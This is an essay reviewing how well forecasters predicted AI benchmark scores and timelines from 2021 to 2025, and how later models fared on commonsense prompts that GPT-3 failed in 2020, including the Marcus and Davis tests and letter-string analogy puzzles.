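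Extrapolation also works reasonably well on the harder tests that replaced these. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted curves to weaker models and checked the predictions against stronger models left out of the fit. Overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-bench, were fairly predictable. But this kind of forecast starts from a known loss or amount of compute. Someone forecasting the best score on a given date also has to guess what companies will build and when they will publish it.

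### The contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley funded a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best published score on each of four tests at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each test had $5,000 in prizes, with more of the money for later dates. Forecasters gave a probability for every possible score, so we can check both how far off they were and how unlikely they had thought the actual score was.

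For June 2022, the forecasters predicted scores of 12.7 percent on MATH and 57.1 percent on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3 percent and about 68 percent. The forecasters had considered scores this high almost impossible, and had thought it very unlikely that any model would pass even 20 percent on MATH.

The other two tests involved images. On Something Something v2, where a program has to recognise actions in short videos, the forecast was 73.0 percent and the result was somewhat higher. On the only test of robustness, a version of CIFAR-10 in which an attacker slightly alters small pictures to fool the program, the forecast was 70.4 percent and the result was somewhat lower. The forecasters had considered both results reasonably likely, and the lower CIFAR-10 result shows that they had not underestimated machine learning across the board.

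The forecast for MATH missed partly because of timing. Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Until then, the record was still 6.9 percent. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked slightly too optimistic, and most of the surprise would have come in the next year's round. A record changes only when somebody publishes a better result, and on a test that few groups are working on, it can stay the same for a year and then rise sharply.

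Steinhardt had also asked for a forecast for 2025, and the forecasters' median was 52 percent. He found this hard to believe at the time, and wrote that he was not sure his own range would have included 50 percent. Minerva nearly reached the forecasters' figure in 2022.

Steinhardt suspected that most researchers in the field would have done worse than the forecasters, since he expected faster progress than his colleagues did and still guessed too low. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were far beyond any model. This evidence is anecdotal, since hardly any researchers had written down a numerical forecast. He discussed what one should and shouldn't conclude from the episode in the talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022).

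### Was it the forecasters or the tool?

Hypermind's interface limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record who took part, wrote in his notes on MMLU, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of a forecast's width.) He later estimated a 40 percent chance that his 90 percent interval would have included the MMLU result if the tool had allowed a wider forecast.

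He didn't accept the excuse for his MATH prediction, which he called "quite poor". He had not used the full width the tool allowed, and he was about 90 percent sure that 50.3 would have been above his 95th percentile anyway.

Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a very good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026. They worked outside Hypermind, with a tool that didn't limit how wide a forecast could be. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast, meaning they saw only a one in four chance of a higher score four years later. Minerva's score must therefore have been much further into the upper tail of what they expected for 2022. This is the best evidence that neither the interface nor a lack of effort explains the miss.

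A reader of Steinhardt's results suggested that a better starting point would have been how fast scores had risen on other tests soon after their release. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. When few people have tried a test and scores are very low, forecasters have little reason to be confident about the next year in either direction. The reader thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80 percent on MATH more than a 5 percent chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards.

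### The 2023 round

On 17 July 2022, about two weeks after Minerva came out, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, along with his reasons. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the results, which were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU.

The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Both were well inside his range, though he had expected slightly more progress on MATH and slightly less on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave similar forecasts but expected a little more progress than he did. Steinhardt thought the crowd had done slightly better.

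The forecasters on Hypermind had until 14 August, a month longer, and again did badly on MMLU. When Steinhardt first looked, their median was 72.5 percent, and he objected publicly that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2 percent. GPT-4's score was far outside their range. They did well on MATH, with a narrow forecast that included the result.

Steinhardt admits that two results are too few to show that anybody had learned to forecast, but his reasoning is some further evidence of skill. He correctly predicted that gains on MMLU would come mainly from larger general models. For MATH, he listed most of the sources of improvement but forgot that larger models are usually trained on more text too.

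A forecaster can also understand the technology well and still lose points by misjudging which results will count. Steinhardt's question did not allow a calculator, because many contest problems become easy when a computer can try a thousand possibilities. In August 2023 another group reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3 percent on MATH when it could run code. That result came after the closing date, but the rule would have excluded it anyway.

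Secrecy caused a different problem because some people knew the answer to a question that others were still forecasting. One participant in both Hypermind and another tournament stayed out of the MMLU questions because he had learned GPT-4's result months before the public.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest organised comparison of experts and generalists began in June 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change over four stages. They earned rewards for giving persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

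By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those concern what AI systems would be able to do. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. QuALITY is a test of questions about long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
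|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did, but they were still surprised. Outcomes given a 25 percent chance should happen a quarter of the time, and here all four happened. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be, because faster progress in AI makes all four outcomes more likely.

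The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were even lower. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55 percent, barely above what Minerva scored in the summer of 2022. Some of them probably had not heard about Minerva when they answered, and the experts may have looked better partly because they had heard about it. The superforecasters' later forecasts were higher. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a reason "to not underestimate future progress".

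The math olympiad was the biggest surprise. Even the result on the MATH benchmark seems to have changed few minds about when an AI would win a gold medal. In 2022, a mathematician who hoped the profession would last another decade remarked that Metaculus's forecast date had hardly moved.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so a general distrust of new technology can't explain why they expected so little of AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

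Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate, and members of the public did much worse. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. It was somewhat better than predicting no change but not better than continuing the trend.

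Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also examined whether people who forecast the near future well have particular views about the long run. They don't seem to, since the correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about catastrophic risk by 2100 was close to zero. Having been right about MATH is therefore not much of a reason to trust someone's forecasts about extinction.

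The next questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will agree by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9 percent. Both groups also expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. The experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion. In a 2023 article on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra called the final range a massive underestimate and expected the most expensive run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

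### Metaculus on benchmarks and chips

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI risk, commissioned 111 forecasting questions on Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy published an analysis of them.

The analyst checked for bias by finding the percentile of the forecast at which each true value landed. With fair forecasts, the true values would be spread evenly across the percentiles, whereas if most landed in the upper half, the crowd had expected too little. The forecasts showed no bias across all questions combined, because opposite errors cancelled out. Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, the number of new research papers and, perhaps slightly, economic indicators.

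The errors on computing deserve limited weight. The largest seem to have come from a jump in graphics chip prices after the pandemic, when supply was short and cryptocurrency miners were buying. Other questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI.

The score used in the analysis compares each forecast with one that treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely:

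score = log₂(p / u)

Here *p* is the probability density that the forecast gave to the true value, and *u* is the density under the know-nothing forecast. The average was 0.70, so the crowd typically gave the true value about 1.6 times the density that the know-nothing forecast did. The average for all such questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times the density. The comparison is a bit unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, unlike most questions on the site.

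Compute also grew more slowly than some people assumed when they worked out dates from GPT-3's curves. Under the assumptions of one 2020 calculation, a model would match people at predicting text once its loss fell to half of GPT-3's, which would take 2.2 million times as much compute. If compute for the largest projects kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it had in previous years, this would happen in about 2027. If the developer instead waited until the run cost $1 billion, with the cost of a given result halving every 16 months, it would happen in 2038.

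Under the first assumption, training compute would have doubled ten times in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, growing about 1,000-fold. Epoch AI estimates that it doubled six times. In the Hypermind contest, Lifland had doubted the fast doubling time because companies could not keep multiplying their spending at that pace. GPT-4 still did better on tests than most forecasters had expected, which fits the pattern on Metaculus of overestimating hardware and underestimating what models would do with it.

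### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts became more accurate in the years after these misses, at least for test scores. In an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores AI models would have at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
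| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact. Epoch AI also calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it later corrected the result in its article from 66.3 to 72.6 percent, which makes the forecast less impressive. OpenAI announced o3, a much better model, while the survey was being set up, so some respondents knew of higher starting scores than those in the table, including 24 percent on FrontierMath and 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

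The median forecast was far too low on Cybench. Some respondents expected companies to withhold high scores on this hacking test because they would attract scrutiny. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, which had rarely happened in the earlier rounds.

The forecasters were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the risk that its models would help someone make biological or similar weapons, which it did.

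The survey's respondents differed from the forecasters of 2021. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from experience and how much from asking a more optimistic group. Within the survey, though, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

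### Dates for human-level AI

A forecast that some kind of AI will arrive in 2050 cannot be scored yet, but readers can check its method, any nearer predictions that came with it, and how the forecaster reacted to new evidence. If the forecaster later changes the date to 2040, that is a change of opinion and doesn't show that 2050 was wrong or that 2040 is right.

The most influential date of this kind comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated when it would become affordable to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People call her method biological anchors because part of it starts from the human brain.

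Finnveden's account of the central model goes roughly like this. Cotra first estimates how much computation the brain does each second. She multiplies this by ten, because artificial networks are probably less efficient, and converts it into a number of parameters, *N*, using the ratio between parameters and computation in existing networks. Scaling laws then give *D*, the number of training samples that a network of that size needs. The training compute grows in proportion to

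N × D × H

where *H*, the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. GPT-3's horizon is one token, about a quarter of a second of reading for a person. If it takes a day to find out whether a plan worked, the horizon is about 350,000 times as long, and so is the bill. The last step is to compare this compute with falling hardware prices. Cotra's best guess was a tenfold fall every eight or nine years.

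Much of the model's value was that it was explicit enough to argue with, but its estimates were very uncertain. The 80 percent interval for *N* alone ran from 3 × 10¹¹, less than twice GPT-3's size, to 10¹⁸. Finnveden noticed that his curves reached near-maximum scores at about the size that Cotra's median gave for transformative AI. He took this as some support for her median, though he wasn't sure that the horizon was a coherent idea.

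Then the Chinchilla paper changed the scaling law that both of them relied on. Cotra's model had assumed that a network with a trillion parameters needs about 160 billion samples, but by DeepMind's figures such a network needs about 21 trillion. When Finnveden reran his copy of the model, this change raised the median compute for the part based on the brain by a factor of about 300. With Cotra's hardware prices, it would take some 20 years to make up for that increase. But the same paper gave anyone who extrapolated test scores a reason to expect results sooner, because it showed how to get a lower loss from the same compute.

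In 2020, Cotra's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2050. In August 2022 she revised it to about 2040 because she had changed her mind about what transformative AI would require and how soon it might come. She was not following a formula, and she had not found that 2050 was wrong.

Lifland writes in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* that he started roughly from Cotra's report, then moved his median date later because he expected shortages of data and other obstacles. By 2022 he had returned it to about 2050, partly because his poor forecast for MATH had forced him to adjust his intuitions. His median later moved to about 2031, according to Epoch AI. Unlike his MATH forecast, these dates cannot be scored.

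AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed much larger numbers of people who publish in the field. In 2022, the combined forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by about 2060. In the autumn 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and was published in January 2024, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. The surveys were little more than a year apart, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between them.

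The same researchers gave much later dates when AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every occupation instead of every task. They said 2164 in the first survey and 2116 in the second. The dates for tasks and occupations should be close together, because occupations are made of tasks. The gap of almost 70 years between them in the second survey suggests that many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the wording.

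The surveys are more useful on nearer milestones, because some of those forecasts can now be checked. Cotra's article in Planned Obsolescence compares the 2016 and mid-2022 rounds. The 2016 respondents were reasonably well calibrated overall, but language and programming advanced faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly. In mid-2022, respondents expected it to take years before a model could write a high school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. Cotra judges that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. Her judgement is hard to dispute for the essay but more debatable for the questions, because ChatGPT also made up facts.

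Forecasters repeatedly moved their dates earlier, which is weak evidence that the old dates were too late. People who weigh evidence properly should not be able to predict which way their forecasts will move. A forecaster who expects to say 2040 next year should say 2040 now. When nearly everyone moves the same way several times, they have probably been reacting too slowly. But these forecasters were all watching the same few models and reading one another, so a thousand revised dates amount to far fewer than a thousand independent observations, and they could all move back if progress stalled.

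## Tests that GPT-3 failed in 2020, repeated on later models

Critics in 2020 rarely forecast scores, but they published questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and anyone with access to a later model could ask it the same questions. In March 2023, GPT-4 gave good answers to all six examples from the best-known critical article of 2020, by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. This is weaker evidence of general progress than it looks, because Marcus and Davis had picked the six from GPT-3's failures and published them, some with the right answers, more than two years earlier.

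### Questions without a true answer

In July 2020, Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access to GPT-3, described one of the first informal tests of the model in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He began each session with OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which contained five factual questions with their answers, and then added his own questions.

GPT-3 did well on ordinary questions. It correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes, that Jefferson was president in 1801 and that Toledo is in the northwest corner of Ohio. It compared weights correctly in four out of five cases, but said a pencil was heavier than a toaster. Lacker thought this was because no web page compares the two.

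Lacker then asked who was president of the United States in years before the country existed. GPT-3 named William Penn for 1700, Richard Bennett for 1650, James I for 1620 and Elizabeth I for 1600. Lacker still found the answers interesting, because each person held power around that time over something connected with the later country. GPT-3 also answered nonsense questions, saying that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did.

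The prompt explains much of this. All five sample questions have a true answer, and each sample reply states it in a full, confident sentence. GPT-3 is therefore likely to continue with another confident sentence and unlikely to reply "that question makes no sense". Lacker pointed this out himself and linked to a prompt by Nick Cammarata that handled nonsense questions, and to two by Gwern, one that got GPT-3 to express uncertainty and one that helped it follow several operations in a row. These also rely on few-shot prompting. For nonsense questions, the prompt shows GPT-3 some silly questions with replies that reject them.

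GPT-3 could distinguish some nonsense questions from sensible ones when the prompt called for it. The fault was still serious, because users who don't suspect that a question is flawed have no reason to write a special prompt. A prompt full of examples of rejected questions might also make the model reject sensible ones, so a fair test needs both sensible and nonsense questions.

GPT-3 also failed on some of Lacker's sensible questions. It gave "nine thousand and ninety-nine" as the number before 10,000. It wrote a correct line of Ruby code to reverse a list, but when he gave it eight numbers to reverse, it put them in the wrong order.

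### The 157 tests by Marcus and Davis

A month later, Marcus and Davis deliberately looked for weaknesses in GPT-3. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 results that Douglas Summers-Stay obtained for them. He ran nine prompts only at temperature zero, where GPT-3 picks the most probable token each time. He ran the other 74 twice, once at zero and once at the settings he preferred, a temperature of 0.7 and a penalty for repeating words. A few prompts are corrected versions of others, so about 80 are distinct.

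Most of the prompts were the beginning of a story that GPT-3 had to continue. Marcus and Davis marked a continuation as a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and flawed if it was nearly right or only barely possible. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed continuations.

In Marcus and Davis's most famous item, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add about a teaspoon of grape juice. The drink looks fine, and you sniff it, but you have a bad cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. At temperature zero, GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead" and a moral about knowing what you drink. At the other settings, it wrote that you enjoy the juice until you notice the look on your brother's face. They marked both continuations as failures, the second because your brother has no reason to look concerned.

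In their comment on the grape juice item, Marcus and Davis suggest that GPT-3 took the juice for a poison. The items next to it point to a simpler explanation, that GPT-3 ignored the ingredient. Marcus and Davis told the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant, and at temperature zero the drinker ended up in hospital every time. They marked all three as successes, but GPT-3 could have produced those endings whatever the ingredient was, since a story in which somebody absentmindedly mixes a drink and can't smell it usually ends badly. If it did, the three successes deserve no more credit than the failure. Marcus and Davis explain the failure in much the same way in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, where they write that the words about death often follow sentences like those in the prompt.

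The article also includes a version of the story that GPT-3 got right. This version added an explanation that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and it ended with two options. GPT-3 chose the safe mixture, though a random guess would have been right half the time. Marcus and Davis reply that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. That unpredictability is a better reason not to rely on GPT-3 than to think it lacked the knowledge.

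### How the selection shaped the totals

Marcus and Davis call their totals "essentially meaningless" and reject the conclusion that GPT-3 manages everyday reasoning about half the time. They designed the prompts to be hard for language software. They also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game continued sensibly, without recording how many they dropped. They firmly discourage researchers from using the list to measure progress, and published it only so that readers of their article could see everything they had done.

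Suppose, for example, that two critics write 800 prompts and a model handles 720 of them, or 90 percent. If the critics discard those 720 and show only the other 80, readers can't tell from any score on the 80 how well the model did on all 800.

One blogger who went through the whole list thought this made even the individual results misleading. The blogger argued that if AI Dungeon and GPT-3 always behaved alike, every recorded test would be a failure. The 71 successes therefore depend on differences between the game's version of GPT-3 and the plain one, and luck in the sampling must have played some part too.

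The blogger also objected to how Marcus and Davis graded the answers. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using his eyeglasses. GPT-3 had him ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis failed this answer because nobody does that in a restaurant, but drinking soup with eyeglasses is also unrealistic. Other prompts read like a page from the middle of a novel, where your brother could look concerned for any number of reasons. GPT-3 was a base model, and a base model should continue a strange story in a strange way.

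This criticism applies to many of the items, but not to the worst failures. In another story, a dining table is too wide to fit through a doorway. GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half, which probably wouldn't solve the problem even in a novel.

GPT-3 passed even that example at Summers-Stay's settings. It had the host take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. In another example, a guest stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The published continuation turns to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, but at temperature zero GPT-3 wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which also counted as a success. For at least two of its six examples, the article printed a failed continuation even though GPT-3 had already produced an acceptable one in August 2020.

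### A false alarm in March 2022

Gary Smith, another sceptic, asked GPT-3 odd questions in January 2022 and repeated them in March. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) reproduces the results. In January he asked four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. GPT-3 gave contradictory answers, and in one of them it asked whether he had a TV. In March he asked twice, and both times GPT-3 advised against it. It also gave sensible endings to two of the prompts from Marcus and Davis.

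Some answers improved overnight. On 18 March, GPT-3 replied that there was "no easy answer" to whether a quarterback should lie down before throwing a football, and the next day that he should not. Smith had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors and concluded that they were correcting answers by hand.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporter Katyanna Quach that the company did not hire people to edit generated answers, and Smith withdrew his claim that it did. The contractors had instead worked on the training data for InstructGPT, which became the default model in January 2022. That change of model probably explains much of the difference between the January and March answers, including the evasive ones, since InstructGPT tended to hedge. Random sampling is enough to explain the answers that changed overnight. A reader who asked several times whether to start a campfire with a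 match or a bat was told to use the match three times and once that either would work.

### Six prompts and then eighty

The best-known rerun came a few months later, when the blogger Scott Alexander gave the article's six examples to OpenAI's newest version of GPT-3. In *My Bet* (2022), he judged four of the continuations right and gave half credit for a fifth. He also tried nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in an article Marcus published in January 2020, and counted between five and seven as right, depending on how strictly they were graded. He tested a similar version of each prompt too, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published wording, and found no sign that it had.

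Alexander argued that some of the remaining errors were caused by the wording of the question. In one prompt, the narrator leaves some keys in a pub and goes home, and the text ends with the unfinished sentence "My keys are now". GPT-3 completed it by putting the keys in a purse. Alexander thought that most people who write "now" in such a sentence mean that the keys have moved. When he asked directly where the keys were, GPT-3 answered that they were on the table in the bar.

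He argued that later models had handled each of Marcus's examples within a year or two, so they would probably handle the next set as well. He did not claim that this refuted Marcus, since a program could improve on every specific complaint and still lack real intelligence.

Marcus and Davis responded by rerunning their whole list on text-davinci-002. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 80 examples, run at one setting, with 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed responses. The success rate had risen from 45 to 50 percent, far less than Alexander's results suggested. The table compares the two reruns on the six published examples.

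| Story | Published in 2020 | Alexander, 2022 | Davis and Marcus, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | You die | Right: you take a sip to check the taste | Flawed: it won't taste great but will probably be fine |
| Table wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Right: remove the table's legs | Success: turn the table sideways |
| Lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Goes to court in the bathing suit | Half credit: does so, but it is not normal attire | Failure: nearly the same answer |
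| Jack already has a top | Buy him a top | Wrong: he will like a bottom | Failure: he will make you buy him a top |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | Right: at the cleaner's | Success: at the cleaner's |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | The Cremation Association | Right: the ash makes it bitter | Success: ash gets into it |

The model did about equally well on these six in both reruns, and the graders differed more than the answers did. Most of the gap between 75 percent and 50 percent comes from the choice of prompts.

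Davis and Marcus explain why this choice favoured Alexander. He tested only prompts that the older model had failed, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. If a model gets each prompt right half the time and never changes, retesting it only on its failures will make it appear to have fixed about half of them. The newer model did get worse on at least one prompt, in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but text-davinci-002 answered five.

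But the rise from 45 to 50 percent is weak evidence too. If every response is treated as independent, a 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 18. The 80 prompts are also the ones left after the screening on AI Dungeon, which Marcus and Davis had called unfit for measuring progress. They marked strictly as well. They called one response to a soup prompt otherwise fine, but failed it because it suggested that a diner without a spoon might ask for a fork.

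The number of successes hardly changed, but their description of the errors shows an improvement that a reader could notice at once. Text-davinci-002 gave far fewer bizarre answers, mostly stayed on the subject and varied less from one run to the next, and its mistakes were subtler.

### Marcus's reply

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the newer models were more likely to get any given example right. But he and Davis had used the examples to illustrate general weaknesses, including in physical, social and biological reasoning, and he saw no sign that those weaknesses had gone. He cared about whether the same kinds of failure would recur, even if models got the original examples right. He also raised the possibility that OpenAI had added the published examples to its training data, which nobody outside the company could check.

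In a new example, Davis told GPT-3 that a cow died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step". GPT-3 answered that the owner must first bury the cow, that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and that the cow would therefore be alive again in nine months at the earliest.

This reply is right that repairing six examples does not show that a model has stopped making mistakes of the same type. But the argument needs a limit, because a critic who can always choose new examples after seeing the model can find failures in anything, including people. To test the claim, one can keep the type of example fixed and measure whether failures on new examples become rarer or stay about as frequent. Marcus partly conceded that failures were becoming rarer when he wrote that he and Davis might find fewer "absolute howlers" per attempt with GPT-4.

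Marcus offered Alexander a bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would need only a day to find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander turned it down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to succeed. The two men disagreed about how much such failures mattered, and rerunning old prompts could not settle that.

### GPT-4 and examples that anyone can read

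GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports a rerun of all fifteen prompts from Alexander's post. The person who ran them judged every one of GPT-4's answers correct. Only six of the fifteen were GPT-3's published failures; the other nine date from GPT-2. GPT-4 was also given a short instruction to complete each prompt in 50 words or less, which presented the story as a task. The prompts behind GPT-3's six published failures had no such instruction.

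By then the prompts were well known, and readers of the post argued about contamination, the possibility that GPT-4 had seen them in training. One strongly suspected that OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-4 on them. Another had reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. A third doubted that training on ordinary web pages containing the examples would help, because those pages showed GPT-3's bad continuations rather than good ones.

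That last argument is only partly right. *GPT-3, Bloviator* appeared in August 2020, about a year before most of GPT-4's training data ends. In it, Marcus and Davis explain that GPT-3 should have suggested tipping the table on its side or taking off the legs, and they mention that shops sell a mixture of cranberry and grape juice. A model trained on that page would have seen sensible solutions next to the prompts. Alexander's page has good continuations too, but he published it in 2022, after most of the training data ends.

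Memorisation is still unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-4 improved by large margins on thousands of test questions that critics had never discussed, and the few reworded prompts also got correct answers. But since the training data is secret, the fifteen answers alone can't show whether a model reasons better about tables and doorways or was trained on text about these particular examples. Marcus made the same complaint about GPT-4 in general, writing that outsiders could not explain its successes or predict its failures without knowing what was in the training set.

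People soon found new failures. Marcus posted that GPT-4 could not understand the word "third", after it had trouble with questions about the third word or letter of a sentence. One reader of the post on the fifteen prompts then tried a few such questions. GPT-4 correctly named the third item in a list of letters and the third word of one sentence, but it said the third word of "What is the third letter of the third word of this sentence" was "third" instead of "the". The reader missed the mistake until somebody else pointed it out. Another reader blamed the splitting of text into tokens, which hides individual letters from the model, though that can't easily explain an error about whole words.

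The same exchange took place again in February 2025. Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a table of American states with their population, area and median income, and some states were missing. He had also asked it to count the vowels in the names of Canada's provinces. Benjamin Todd reran the test in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* and pointed out that Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o. Todd used o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It listed all 50 states. Todd asked for the vowels in the states' names instead of the provinces', and the counts seemed right to him, though he expected that a careful check would still find some errors in the data.

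The questions were only about a week old, so o1 can't have seen them in training. In that respect, Todd's rerun is better evidence than the one on GPT-4. But the test was small and easy, and Todd, who wanted to show that the critic was out of date, had no need to look for questions that o1 would fail.

### Letter strings, from GPT-3 to altered alphabets

Rule-based puzzles avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can generate as many new items as they like and then change the rule. Melanie Mitchell's *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* used such puzzles in August 2020. She took them from Copycat, a small world of letter strings that Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the early 1980s to study how people make analogies.

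In the simplest puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change pqr in the same way. Most people answer pqs, because the last letter moved one step along the alphabet. Harder puzzles require the solver to carry the idea over to something that looks different:

- For ppqqrr, the natural answer is ppqqss, where the last pair of letters takes the role of the last letter.
- For mrrjjj, one can answer mrrkkk. One can also notice groups of one, two and three letters and answer mrrjjjj, so that the length of the last group moves one step along instead.
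- For xyz, there is no letter after z, so the solver has to find another way to keep the analogy.
- If axbxcx changes to abc, then xpxqxr should change to pqr. Here the solver has to drop every x, although the x now comes before each of the other letters.

Some of these puzzles have more than one good answer, so scoring them involves judgement. But they don't require knowledge of everyday things such as juice or furniture, and a wrong answer can't be excused as good fiction.

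In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, of the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that GPT-3 achieved human-level results on newly written letter-string puzzles without any solved examples in the prompt. They also tested number patterns, verbal analogies and analogies between stories, and concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in large language models. Because the letter strings were new, the exact puzzles and their answers could not have been in the training data. GPT-3 may still have depended on the order of the ordinary alphabet, which must appear often in that data, along with many older puzzles of the same form.

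Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested for this with variants that are less likely to appear in training data, and GPT-3 failed even the easiest of them. One change was a larger interval between letters. After a, c, e, the next letter is g, but a solver who has only learned to recite the alphabet is likely to write f. Hodel and West also gave the variants to people, mainly to confirm that the puzzles were reasonable.

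The alphabet itself can also change. If the prompt says that the alphabet now begins k, d, w, q, then kdw should become kdq, by the same rule that turns abc into abd. A person who understands the rule can apply it to the new order, if slowly, but a model that depends on familiar sequences has none to use. A model that fails may still understand the analogy, because it must also learn the new order from the prompt and could lose its place in it.

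Two commentaries had used scrambled alphabets of this kind to dispute the 2023 result. In April 2024, Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the critics had misunderstood some of the original test materials, and that language models can solve the altered puzzles too. This reply does not support every claim about GPT-3, because the models that succeeded in 2024 may not be the one that failed in 2023.

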